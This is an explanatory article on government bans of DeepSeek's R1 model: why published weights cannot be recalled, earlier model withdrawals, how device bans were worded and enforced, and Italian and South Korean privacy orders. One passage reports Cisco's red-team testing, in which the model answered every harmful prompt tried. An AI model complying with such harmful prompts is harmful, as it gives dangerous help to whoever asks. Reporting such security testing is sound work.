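# Government bans on using a released AI model, and the model's continued availability

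## Published weights, and why copies stay in circulation

A government imposes a use ban on an AI model when it forbids certain people, bodies or systems under its authority to use the model or a service built on it. Governments began issuing such bans in quick succession after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model named R1. DeepSeek offered R1 through a website and also published the model itself as a set of files, free to download. No one has been able to recall those copies since, so the model has remained available throughout the bans.

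A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists of a fairly short piece of software and a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and during training the developer's computers adjust them repeatedly until the program predicts text well. Training is the expensive part. The software for running the finished model is ordinary and easy to get, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run it.

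Developers choose how much of a model to release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, arranges the options on a scale. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people can use it through an app or connect their software to it through a programming interface (API). A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for download, whatever the licence says about use. At the far end of the scale, the training data and training code are public too. R1 is an open-weight model. DeepSeek called it "open-source", which overstates its openness, because the OSAI Index, a catalogue that grades the openness of AI models, found nothing about the training data in R1's technical paper. The difference between open-weight and open-source hardly matters for a ban, since a person can run a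 model without seeing its training data.

### An app, an API and a set of files

In its release notice, DeepSeek announced that its website and API were live, and that anyone could also take their own copy of the code and weights under the MIT License.

The website, the phone app and the API are hosted services. A user's question goes to DeepSeek's servers, where the model runs, and the answer comes back. With the API, a customer's program sends the questions, and DeepSeek charges by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. At release, the price was $2.19 per million output tokens. With all three services, DeepSeek receives every question and can quickly change the model or switch it off.

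R1's files are stored in a repository, a site from which people download models. Hugging Face has been the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Someone who downloads R1 there and runs it on hardware they own or rent is self-hosting. Their questions stay on that hardware, and DeepSeek need not know that the user exists. DeepSeek's model card, the documentation page that accompanies the files, gives the address of the company's chat site in one section and instructions for running the models locally in the next.

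Other companies can also download the weights and host the model themselves. The American chipmaker NVIDIA has done so, and it notes in the service's documentation, *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1*, that it neither owns nor developed the model. Customers of that service use DeepSeek's weights on NVIDIA's terms. "Using DeepSeek" can therefore refer to quite different acts, and a ban has to specify which of them it means.

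The files are covered by the MIT licence, which software developers have used for decades. It lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice attached, and it has no clause for terminating that permission. DeepSeek clarified that the permission includes commercial use and derivative works.

A derivative model is made from another model's weights, by training them further, compressing them or merging them with others. In distillation, a developer trains a second model on the outputs of the first, which doesn't require access to the first model's weights. DeepSeek combined the two methods to make the six smaller models it released alongside R1. It took open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen series and Meta's Llama series and trained them further on 800,000 samples prepared with R1. Such models can be hard to classify. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B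 carries DeepSeek's name and was trained on R1's outputs, but it started from weights that Meta released under its own licence.

Lawyers and engineers sometimes define a derivative model differently. An earlier DeepSeek licence, as recorded in the software licence database ScanCode LicenseDB, includes distilled models in its definition. A model's provenance is the record, or the inferred history, of which earlier models went into it.

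### What a state can forbid

A government that objects to a model can forbid officials to install or open it on government devices. It can also refuse to buy products that contain the model or to hire contractors who use it on the job. It can order app stores to drop the app and network operators to block the website, which affects everyone in the country. It can place duties on the repositories that store the model's files and the cloud companies that rent out machines to run them. It can also prohibit possession, which makes it an offence to keep the files on a disk at home.

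This list ranks the measures by how many people they affect, and ranking them by how many copies they affect would give a somewhat different order. Blocking the app and the website affects a whole population but cuts off only the hosted service, which a person who already has the weights doesn't need. Duties on hosts are the first measure on the list aimed at the public supply of the files, and they bind only hosts within the government's jurisdiction. Only a law against possession covers private copies, and enforcing it still requires someone to find them.

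Availability here means whether a person who wants a copy of the model can still get one and run it. A use ban can fully succeed in removing the model from every ministry laptop without changing its availability.

### How one upload becomes many copies

The files are large, though less of an obstacle than they sound. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which for present purposes are the individual weights, and DeepSeek published them in a format that takes one byte for each. That makes 671 gigabytes. Network speeds count bits, of which there are eight in a byte, so on a connection of 1 gigabit per second the sum runs:

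671 billion bytes × 8 = 5,368 billion bits

5,368 billion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 5,368 seconds, or about 90 minutes

Hugging Face's page lists 685 billion parameters because, as SemiAnalysis explains, the files include an extra module of 14 billion, which adds about two minutes to the download. The calculation assumes that the connection runs at full speed throughout, which it seldom does. At a tenth of that speed, the download takes 15 hours. The files fit on a one-terabyte disk.

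Once someone has finished downloading the model, it is beyond the developer's control. If DeepSeek deleted its own page a minute later, the downloaded files would still work, because running them doesn't require a connection to the company.

A mirror is a copy that somebody uploads again under another account or on another site. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for adapting models, has one on Hugging Face itself, titled *DeepSeek-R1*. Ollama's *deepseek-r1* is in a separate repository, from which a user can download and start a version of the model with a single command. To remove all the mirrors, someone would have to identify each one and persuade or compel its host to take it down.

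Peer-to-peer sharing needs no central server to host the file. In BitTorrent, the best-known system, the software cuts a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads pieces also passes them on to others. The shared link contains a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents, which the software uses to find any computer that has matching data. The link works as long as one person with a complete copy stays connected.

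People then change the files. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, which somewhat reduces its quality. Unsloth (2025) offered compressed versions of R1 of between 131 and 212 gigabytes. The smallest uses less than 1.6 bits per parameter on average and takes under 18 minutes to download over the same 1-gigabit line. Its hash is unrelated to the original's, so searching for the original file by its hash will not find it. Further training changes the weights themselves, and whoever does it usually gives the resulting model a new name.

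The last group is offline copies, such as those on a disk in a drawer, in a backup, or on a laboratory machine without an internet connection. Outsiders cannot count these copies, and anyone who has one can use it to set up a new mirror years later.

Bengio and colleagues write that weights "cannot be recalled" after release and that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". They add that when GitHub or Hugging Face takes a model down, casual users may have real trouble finding it elsewhere, which can be a significant barrier to those among them who mean harm. Motivated users can still get the model if someone has downloaded it and either rehosted or stored it. A model that nobody downloaded before its developer withdrew it could therefore disappear. When a model is in demand, however, people copy it within hours, as the cases of 2023 and 2024 show.

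*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it only hosts: update the safety filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer, or shut the model down. Once users have the weights, the developer can do none of this to their copies. A government that acts through the developer faces the same limits.

### Withdrawals in 2023 and 2024

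Before any government tried to restrict R1, three companies had tried to withdraw their own models, or at least stopped offering them. None acted under a state order, but the cases are still useful because a company withdrawing its own model knows what it released and where, and may be able to rely on copyright.

Meta did not intend to make the weights of its LLaMA model public. On 24 February 2023, it began offering them to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, according to the newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA*, a BitTorrent link to the entire package appeared on the message board 4chan. Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked about it for *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

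The programmer Shawn Presser, writing as shawwn, then made the model easier to copy. He explained in *llama-dl*, a page on the code-hosting site GitHub, that the leaker had left a personal download link from Meta inside the torrent and that it still worked. He used it to download all four sizes of the model, 235 gigabytes, in 98 minutes, and posted a script so that others could do the same. Meta disabled the link a couple of hours after the page went up, but Presser had already copied everything to another storage service, and he changed the script to download from there.

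Takedown requests followed. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, posted one of them and cautioned users against uploading the weights. In a copyright notice dated 20 March 2023, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove Presser's page, and GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, consisting of the original and other users' copies. But Presser had published a script on GitHub for downloading the weights, not the weights themselves. Those were stored elsewhere, and the torrent did not depend on GitHub.

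The LLaMA weights were still available after the notice. Neko-Institute-of-Science's *LLaMA-7B-HF*, a Hugging Face page with a converted version of the weights, gave a new torrent link for every model size, with a file name dated 4 April 2023, two weeks after the notice. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask what the company had done to trace the model and whether it had sent takedown notices. They had already concluded that open models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors".

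Microsoft's case a year later was faster and involved no leak. On 15 April 2024 a team of its researchers published WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which, like the MIT licence, allows anyone to redistribute the model. Within hours the weights were gone from the team's page. When a user asked whether they would come back, WizardLM replied on Hugging Face that the team had "accidentally missed" a required step, toxicity testing, and would release the model again once it finished the test. Microsoft's rules required an internal Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication, according to a report in The Information relayed by Slashdot.

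Microsoft deleted its WizardLM-2 models within hours of publishing them, but that was long enough for people to copy them. The largest published version, WizardLM-2 8x22B, has 141 billion parameters. At the common two bytes per parameter, that is 282 gigabytes, which takes less than 40 minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second. Several people had put copies back on GitHub and Hugging Face by the time 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* appeared the following week. OctoAI, a company that ran models for paying customers, had also quickly listed a copy. It used the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the model that Microsoft's team had started from, so customers could not tell from the name that Microsoft was involved.

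The user alpindale re-uploaded the largest version to Hugging Face as *WizardLM-2-8x22B*. In July 2026, more than two years after Microsoft withdrew the model, the page still recorded 9,808 downloads in the previous month. The withdrawal did very little to the two versions already released, but it kept a third private. The team had announced a 70-billion-parameter version for the coming days but had not yet uploaded it, so nobody outside Microsoft could mirror it.

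On 29 August 2024, the New York company Runway removed the original page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, from Hugging Face. Stanford researchers had found in December 2023 that LAION, a database of web images used to train such models, contained links to child sexual abuse material. One of them, David Thiel, called for the withdrawal of models that could still produce such images. Days before the removal, another researcher, David Evan Harris, had asked why version 1.5 was still on Hugging Face. Runway, however, described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

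Stability AI, the company most people associate with Stable Diffusion, had earlier asked Hugging Face to take that page down as a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrew the request. The Hugging Face discussion thread *Legal issue(s)* records both the request and the withdrawal.

After Runway removed its upload, copies reappeared on the same site. *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, a page by ZXC172, reproduces the description from an archive kept by the organisation Comfy-Org and links to a file there that is described as having the same hash as Runway's upload, meaning the two files are identical. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, by flishh, offers a mirror and disclaims any connection with Runway. A mirror keeps a file available even if few people visit it, and some of these pages get almost no traffic; ZXC172's had three downloads in the month before the figure was recorded.

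The three cases show that when owners removed a model that had an audience, copies stayed within reach of anyone prepared to search, whether the removal came within hours or after two years. The cases don't show how many people looked for one of these models, failed to find it and gave up, and there may have been many. They also don't cover obscure models, which might never be copied at all.

### R1 in its first two weeks

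DeepSeek placed the MIT licence file in R1's repository on 20 January 2025. It published eight models together: R1, a related experimental model named R1-Zero, and the six smaller distilled models. People had an obvious reason to want the files, because in DeepSeek's own tests R1 performed about as well as o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI then offered only as a hosted service. On a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, R1 scored 97.3% and o1 scored 96.4%.

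DeepSeek's licence for R1 let anyone copy and share the model, so people who did so were acting lawfully. Meta could allege infringement to GitHub over LLaMA, but DeepSeek would have had no comparable complaint against a mirror of R1, even if it had come to regret the release.

The small models brought the release to many people without server rooms. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, takes up about 3 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and downloads in less than half a minute at 1 gigabit per second. It is far weaker than R1, so a count of "DeepSeek" copies that combines the two can mislead. The full model was hard to run because of the hardware it needed. Weights & Biases' *Unsloth unveils 1.58 bit DeepSeek R1* reported that by 28 January, eight days after the release, Unsloth had cut the model from 720 gigabytes to 131. Unsloth kept the model working by compressing some layers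 of the network much more than others. It said that a computer with 20 gigabytes of ordinary memory could run the result, very slowly.

Both R1's weights and its outputs spread. The newsletter Interconnects identified Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a public collection of 17,000 worked solutions in mathematics and coding, as the first meaningful dataset for distilling R1, and expected many more to follow. A developer who trains a model on such a collection passes on some of R1's way of reasoning without using R1's weights.

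According to fdaudens, a Hugging Face user who followed the site's download statistics, DeepSeek's eight original models were downloaded 540,000 times in the first seven days. By then other users had made more than 550 new models from them, which had been downloaded 2.5 million times. On 2 February, less than two weeks after the release, fdaudens counted more than 800 derivatives with over 6 million downloads, compared with 2 million for the originals. These figures count file requests, and one person or automated system can make many, so the number of users is smaller and unknown. The originals' share of downloads, about a quarter, is more informative than the totals. If Hugging Face had deleted all of DeepSeek's own pages that day, it would have removed the source of only that quarter.

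## Bans on government devices, January to July 2025

Governments issued the first orders against DeepSeek in the same two weeks that users copied R1 and built hundreds of derivative models from it. By late January 2025, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in the United States, and some officials were using the chatbot at work, which the orders prohibited. Most of the people who wrote the orders had the app and the website in mind, and a single noun in an order could determine whether it also covered the downloaded weights.

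### The first orders

On 24 January, four days after R1's release, an email told members of the US Navy to "refrain from downloading, installing, or using the DeepSeek model in any capacity", according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). This wording would cover the weights as well as the app, and the email also ruled out personal use. The Navy later told Stars and Stripes (2025) that people had misinterpreted internal correspondence about generative AI as a specific ban on DeepSeek. The email was genuine, but it is weak evidence that the Navy had made a rule about one company's model.

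The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, moved to block DeepSeek's website late on 28 January. By then Defense Department employees had been connecting their work computers to the company's Chinese servers for at least two days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Staff Used DeepSeek’s Chatbot for Days Before Block* (2025). Around 30 January the House of Representatives' administrative office told staff not to install DeepSeek on House phones, computers and tablets. NASA issued a memo on 31 January against using it on the agency's devices and networks, or with the agency's data anywhere.

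Texas became the first US state to ban DeepSeek from government devices, also on 31 January. Governor Greg Abbott added it and five other Chinese-linked apps to a list of prohibited technologies the state had drawn up for TikTok and similar products. The ban bars state employees and contractors from using the apps on state devices or on personal devices they use for work, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025).

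Other governments acted within days. Taiwan barred its government departments from using DeepSeek's service, and South Korea's industry minister temporarily blocked employees' access, according to Insurance Journal's country-by-country list, *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). In Australia, Stephanie Foster, secretary of the Department of Home Affairs, issued Direction 001-2025 on 4 February under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the federal government's security rules. The direction binds the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth, including the Electoral Commission and the Bureau of Meteorology, according to HR Career's *DeepSeek sees government bans*.

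New York announced its ban on 10 February and Virginia on 11 February. By mid-April StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025) listed 12 states, including Kansas, which had passed a law. The list included only states that had publicly announced a ban, so it left out Oregon, whose chief information security officer had sent agencies a restricted memo on 12 February. BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* later counted at least 17 states.

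US federal departments continued to act one at a time. In March, Reuters reported that bureaus of the Commerce Department had told staff to keep DeepSeek off government equipment, and on 28 March the Energy Department issued its own guidance. In July, the Czech government barred its public administration from using any of DeepSeek's services, and late that month a Dutch government spokesperson said civil servants could not use the app. Data-protection regulators were separately acting against the app on behalf of the general public.

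### What each order forbids

The orders differ most in what they ban. A ban on "the model" would prohibit an official from self-hosting R1 on an agency server, but a ban on "the app" would not, because self-hosting requires neither the app nor the website.

| Order (2025) | What it names | Whom and what it covers | A copy on the agency's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy email, 24 January | "the DeepSeek model in any capacity" | Navy members, at work and in private | Forbidden, if the email was an order |
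| Texas list, 31 January | "DeepSeek" | State employees and contractors; state devices, and personal ones used for work | Unclear |
| Taiwan, February (press summary) | DeepSeek's service | Government departments | Unclear; the summary mentions only the service |
| Australia, Direction 001-2025, 4 February | "DeepSeek products, applications and web services" | Commonwealth entities; government systems and devices | Unclear from the official summary |
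| South Australia, 5 February | The same phrase, with a definition | State agencies; government systems and devices | Allowed on conditions |
| South Korea's industry ministry, February (press summary) | Access to DeepSeek | Ministry employees | Unclear |
| New York, 10 February (press summary) | DeepSeek's AI application | State-managed devices and networks | Unclear |
| Virginia, Executive Order 46, 11 February | The app and "any other application" by the company | State employees and contractors; state devices; anyone on state wireless networks | Unclear |
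| Florida's finance department, 19 February | "the application or website interface" | Department employees; department-issued devices | Outside the wording |
| US Commerce Department, reported in March | "applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek" | Staff; government equipment | Unclear |
| US Energy Department, 28 March | "DeepSeek and its products" | Department equipment; personal devices that access its networks | Forbidden, on one university's reading, except for approved research |
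| Czech Republic, July (press summary) | Any of DeepSeek's services | Public administration | Unclear; the summary mentions only services |

The Florida wording comes from *CFO Directive 2025-01*, by the state's chief financial officer, Patronis (2025). It is the easiest to apply because a file of weights is neither an application nor a website interface.

Texas's list of prohibited technologies named only "DeepSeek", so state bodies had to decide for themselves what the ban covered. McLarty (2025), in *Updated Prohibited Technology Guidance*, wrote to the Texas A&M University System on 5 February that the state's technology department had not clarified whether the ban included the open-source model. Because the list covers developers as well as software, he presumed the entry meant the company and everything it makes. He told the system's members to keep staff from using the app, the website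 and the downloadable model. Texas A&M University's *Cloud Services and Research* still applied that interpretation in October 2025.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Prohibited Technology and Covered Applications*, however, lists "DeepSeek (app)", while the Texas Department of Transportation's *Prohibited Technologies List* (2026) lists DeepSeek as a prohibited developer. A researcher who runs R1 on a university server could therefore be breaking the rule at one Texas university and complying with it at another. In January 2026 the state added more developers of open-weight models, including Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* (2026). The state again gave only the names, so it is also unclear whether the ban covers Alibaba's Qwen models.

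The Governor of Virginia's *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025) forbids the DeepSeek app and "any other application" that the company has developed, but it doesn't make clear whether the ban covers self-hosted copies of the model. In ordinary technical usage, model weights are not an application because they are not a program, so on that reading the order would permit a self-hosted copy. But the order also describes DeepSeek as a "large language model" and a "chatbot" in the same phrase, without distinguishing them, so a cautious administrator could read the ban as covering both.

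Virginia Tech, a state university, blocked DeepSeek's website and told staff to delete the app, according to its *Commonwealth of Virginia Executive Order restricts access to DeepSeek* (2025). It referred researchers who wanted to work with downloaded models to its research computing office, but did not say whether DeepSeek's models were allowed.

Two Australian states explicitly addressed the model's weights. The ruling by the South Australian Government (2025) and the Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* both define DeepSeek products as anything the company or its affiliates supply, directly or indirectly. Both exclude open-source language models if the entire codebase is open to inspection, the model runs locally on a government system, and the agency has suitable safeguards in place. The two definitions match almost word for word, which suggests a common source, possibly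 the federal direction. The public summary in the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* has neither a definition nor an exclusion.

The condition about the codebase fits ordinary software better than a language model. An inspector can read a program's code to learn what it will do, but a model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which nobody can read that way. An agency could argue that R1 meets the condition because the code for running it is public, or that it fails because its training data is not public.

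The US Energy Department went furthest in the other direction. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the March memo barred "DeepSeek and its products" from the department's equipment and from personal devices that connect to its networks. *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025* (Ewart and Nomura, 2025) told University of Idaho employees that the ban included downloadable open-weight models and applied to any equipment bought with the department's money. On 30 April, *Department of Energy Guidance on DeepSeek Flow-Down Requirements* (Wilcox, 2025) passed the ban on to every subcontractor of Battelle Energy Alliance, a contractor at Idaho National Laboratory, and to those subcontractors' own subcontractors.

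Even so, the Energy Department let two of its national laboratories test the model under controlled conditions. Bridget Carper, the department's deputy chief information officer for technology, said in FedScoop's *Department of Energy national labs studied DeepSeek, and ‘positives’ may be approved* that "there's value in testing the open models". The laboratories found a couple of features that the department might approve.

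Other exemptions were mostly for investigators. Virginia allows use for public safety if the responsible secretary certifies it. Australia's federal direction is stricter than the country's 2023 TikTok ban because agencies can seek an exemption only for national security and regulatory work, including law enforcement, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. In the state of Victoria, an exempt agency must keep the app on a separate device with no access to official information, log in with a generic email address, and enter only public material. These conditions would let an investigator see how the app behaves but make it nearly useless for office work.

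### Data in China, and flaws in the app

Governments gave broadly similar reasons. The main one, which Gherezgiher (2025) set out in the Oregon memo *Blocking Access to DeepSeek AI on State Resources*, was that DeepSeek collects what users type, details of their devices and the rhythm of their keystrokes. It stores this data on servers in China, where the law lets the authorities obtain it. Foster's direction in Australia also cited the extent of the data collection and the risk of "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government".

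Virginia also cited specific faults that security researchers had found. The app contained code that could send login details to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company barred from operating in the US. The iPhone version switched off an Apple safeguard against sending data unencrypted. The security company Wiz had found an exposed DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of sensitive information, including chat histories. Cisco, the network equipment maker, had tried to get the model to answer harmful prompts and succeeded every time.

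An agency that runs the weights on its own server avoids almost all of these faults, because they belong to the hosted service. International Business Times' *Finance Ministry urges employees to avoid using ChatGPT, DeepSeek for official work* reports that India's technology ministry said hosting open-source models on Indian servers could manage the privacy concerns. The finance ministry's advice to its staff also concerned confidentiality, and it warned against both DeepSeek and ChatGPT, an American service. Missouri S&T, a US university, told its researchers not to use DeepSeek's website, app or API, but let them use the open-source model locally, or through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, with data that was already public.

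Cisco's result is different because it concerns how readily the model itself complies with harmful requests, and anyone who downloads the weights gets that weakness too. Censorship, which New York and Taiwan both raised, may also come with the weights. A congressional committee quoted by BGR attributed it to the model itself. Virginia therefore cited a weakness of the model to support an order whose operative words cover only applications. The mismatch at Texas A&M is the opposite, because its ban on local copies goes further than the governor's complaint about "data-harvesting AI" would require.

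### How an agency enforces a ban

Government IT departments already had the tools for this because they had used them to block TikTok. Under the 2023 edition of the Office of the Texas Governor's *Model Security Plan for Prohibited Technologies*, agencies must limit access to app stores on managed devices, which are phones and computers whose settings the employer controls from a central console. This prevents staff from installing unauthorised apps. Agencies must also find and remove any prohibited products already on the devices, and on phones they must be able to remove them remotely or erase the whole phone. Their firewalls must block the prohibited services' domains, including for staff who connect from home through the agency's private network.

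Other governments also combined controls on devices with controls on networks. The Queensland Government's *DeepSeek products, applications and web services policy* (2025) suggested using fleet-management software to find and delete the app, and internet filters to block the web service. Oregon blocked downloads of the app on state phones and restricted access at several points on the network. Virginia's governor signed an order on 11 February that gave employees until the next day to delete the app and agencies until 18 February to confirm compliance in writing.

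Domain blocking works by interrupting a lookup that comes before almost any connection. When someone types deepseek.com into a browser, the computer first looks up the site's numerical address in a directory service called the domain name system (DNS). A filtering service, such as the Cisco product that Texas A&M's security team used, withholds the address if the name is on its list. It can also log the request, so the security team can see which device tried to connect and when. FedScoop reported that the US Agriculture Department had stopped at least one attempt to reach DeepSeek's site by August 2025.

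These controls work well against the hosted service, because every use of it involves contact with DeepSeek's servers, but they don't work the same way against the weights. Suppose an engineer at an agency downloads one of the small distilled models from Hugging Face. The request goes to Hugging Face's domain, which an agency with software developers has good reason to leave unblocked. The engineer renames the file and loads it in a program that can run any developer's models. An inventory of installed software will list the program, but not whose weights it has loaded. The running model sends no traffic to DeepSeek that a firewall could block or a log could record.

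Searching the disk for R1's files by their hashes would find an exact copy, even a renamed one, but not a compressed version such as Unsloth's.

The Pentagon's experience suggests that a model's files can go unnoticed on government computers even when nobody hides them. Military personnel began downloading an earlier DeepSeek release to their workstations in autumn 2024, according to a source in The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025). Security teams raised no concern because they hadn't realised that the code came from China. Some of the services started looking for such code on individual machines and removing it only after R1 became famous.

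Use of a model through a third party's service is even harder to detect from network logs. While the Pentagon was blocking DeepSeek's website, thousands of its personnel were using a DeepSeek model through Ask Sage, an authorised software platform, according to its founder, Nicolas Chaillan. Ask Sage doesn't connect them directly to Chinese servers, so a network log would show only visits to an approved supplier. Ask Sage was open about the model, but if a supplier renames one, as OctoAI did with Microsoft's withdrawn WizardLM-2 in 2024, nothing in the customer's logs identifies it.

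A stricter control is to allow only programs on an approved list. On a laptop set up this way, the engineer's general-purpose program won't start unless the IT department has approved it, regardless of whose weights the engineer wanted to load. This method is less effective for software developers and researchers, the staff most likely to want a model's weights, because they often need permission to run their own programs.

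To control copies of the weights, agencies therefore depend largely on staff obeying the rule and admitting past use. Battelle's subcontractors had to report any DeepSeek installation on a machine that could reach the Energy Department's network. Virginia Tech warned that employees and students who broke its rule could face disciplinary action. Such threats probably deter most employees, who have little reason to risk their jobs to use DeepSeek when other chatbots are available.

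### Use outside work

The orders placed almost no restrictions on private use. South Australia's ruling covers personal devices only when staff use them to access government data. Wilcox's letter to subcontractors excluded personal use on devices without access to the department's network. A Virginia Tech student could still use DeepSeek on a personal laptop by switching from the campus network to a phone connection.

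Limiting the bans to government devices was arguably inconsistent with the danger some politicians described. In a letter of 3 March urging state governors to ban the app from government equipment, the US representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood warned that users were unknowingly giving the Chinese Communist Party "contracts, documents, and financial records". Private companies and citizens also have such papers, and a ban on government devices does not protect them. Sussan Ley, then deputy leader of Australia's opposition, could only advise individuals to "think carefully" about whether to remove the app from their own devices.

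The governments said they had imposed the bans to protect government data. Andrew Charlton, Australia's special envoy for cybersecurity, acknowledged that DeepSeek would still be available on private devices, but said that the exposure of government systems was "the main source of the risk". A government can impose such a ban quickly because it owns the equipment and employs the users, whereas banning public use would need a different legal basis. At least at the Pentagon, the orders cut off a channel through which official information had been reaching servers in China. They required nothing of Hugging Face or any other repository, so the public could still download R1.

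Officials' use of personal phones for work is the more serious gap in protecting government data. Several of the orders therefore restrict what staff do with the data as well as which device they use. NASA's memo covers the agency's data wherever staff handle it, and Texas's ban includes personal devices that employees use for work. South Australia prohibits staff from entering any government information into DeepSeek. An agency can enforce these rules on a personal device only if the employee has let it install management software; otherwise it relies on the employee to comply.

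## Data-protection orders against the DeepSeek app, 2025 to 2026

The bans on government devices left the public free to use DeepSeek. Data-protection authorities could go further, because they enforce privacy law against private companies on behalf of everyone whose data those companies hold. In the European Union, that law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which places most of its duties on the controller. Article 4(7) defines the controller as whoever decides, alone or with others, the purposes and means of processing personal data. DeepSeek is the controller for its app because it decides what the app collects, where the data go and how long they are kept. The authorities therefore dealt with the company about its service and did not rule on the model.

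DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so no one national authority took charge for the whole bloc. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) lists 13 EU countries where, by mid-February 2025, regulators had questioned the company, received complaints about it or warned the public. The authorities in Italy and Berlin took the strongest action against the app in Europe, while South Korea's regulator obtained the most changes.

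### Italy

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, sent questions to the two companies that run the service, Hangzhou DeepSeek and Beijing DeepSeek. It asked which personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China. It also asked what they had used to train the model, and whether that included personal data scraped from the web. The Garante's press release, *IA*, cited a possible high risk to the data of millions of people in Italy.

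DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to its processing of personal data. The Garante checked these statements and then reported its findings in an order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). The app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, and the QR code on DeepSeek's website no longer led to it. But the website still worked, and existing users could log in. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations at the time, which it blamed on "large-scale malicious attacks".

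The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU (Article 3(2)(a)). The Garante considered it beyond doubt that DeepSeek was doing so in Italy, and it found breaches of seven articles. DeepSeek had failed to answer the authority's main questions (Article 31). Its privacy policy was available only in English and left out required information (Articles 12 to 14), including the legal basis for each use of the data (Article 6). It stored data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires (Article 32), and it had no representative in the EU (Article 27).

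On 30 January, the Garante ordered both companies to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy "in the context of the DeepSeek service". The order took effect as soon as they received it, and violating it can lead to fines and a criminal penalty. The Garante called the measure a "definitive limitation", but it opened an investigation and reserved the right to decide differently when the investigation ends.

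DeepSeek removed the app from the Italian stores within a day of receiving the Garante's questions, before the Garante issued its order. The Garante relied on DeepSeek to turn away website users in Italy. It addressed the order only to the two companies and gave no instructions to internet providers, app stores or repositories.

In June 2025 a second Italian authority, the competition and consumer regulator AGCM, opened a consumer-law case over DeepSeek's failure to warn users that its chatbot may produce false information, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026). Until then DeepSeek had displayed only a generic notice, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. After DeepSeek made binding commitments, AGCM closed the case on 16 December 2025 without finding that the company had broken the law.

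AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) reports that, as a result, DeepSeek added a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and clearer information for people about to register. DeepSeek also agreed to invest in reducing false answers, while acknowledging that current technology cannot prevent them entirely. AGCM closed similar cases against the French company Mistral and the Turkish operator of NOVA AI. The companies had 120 days to comply or risk fines, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

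AGCM obtained Italian-language warnings for a service that the Garante, another Italian authority, had forbidden to process the data of people in Italy. AGCM would have had little reason to ask for the warnings unless people in Italy were still using DeepSeek, so the Garante's order had probably not ended access. The order was still in force at last report, on 29 January 2026.

### South Korea

DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea, where it launched its service on 15 January 2025. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) sent it a formal inquiry on 31 January. DeepSeek replied that it had not taken Korean privacy law into account when launching worldwide, and by late February it had appointed a local representative.

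The PIPC expected the necessary changes to take a long time. It recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service in the meantime to stop concerns from spreading, and the company accepted, according to a press release quoted by Fortune (2025). The suspension began on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025). It stopped only new downloads from the app stores, so people who had already installed the app could keep using it. Nam Seok, the head of the PIPC's investigation bureau, said that DeepSeek had stopped the downloads voluntarily, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*, although some news reports described it as a suspension by the regulator.

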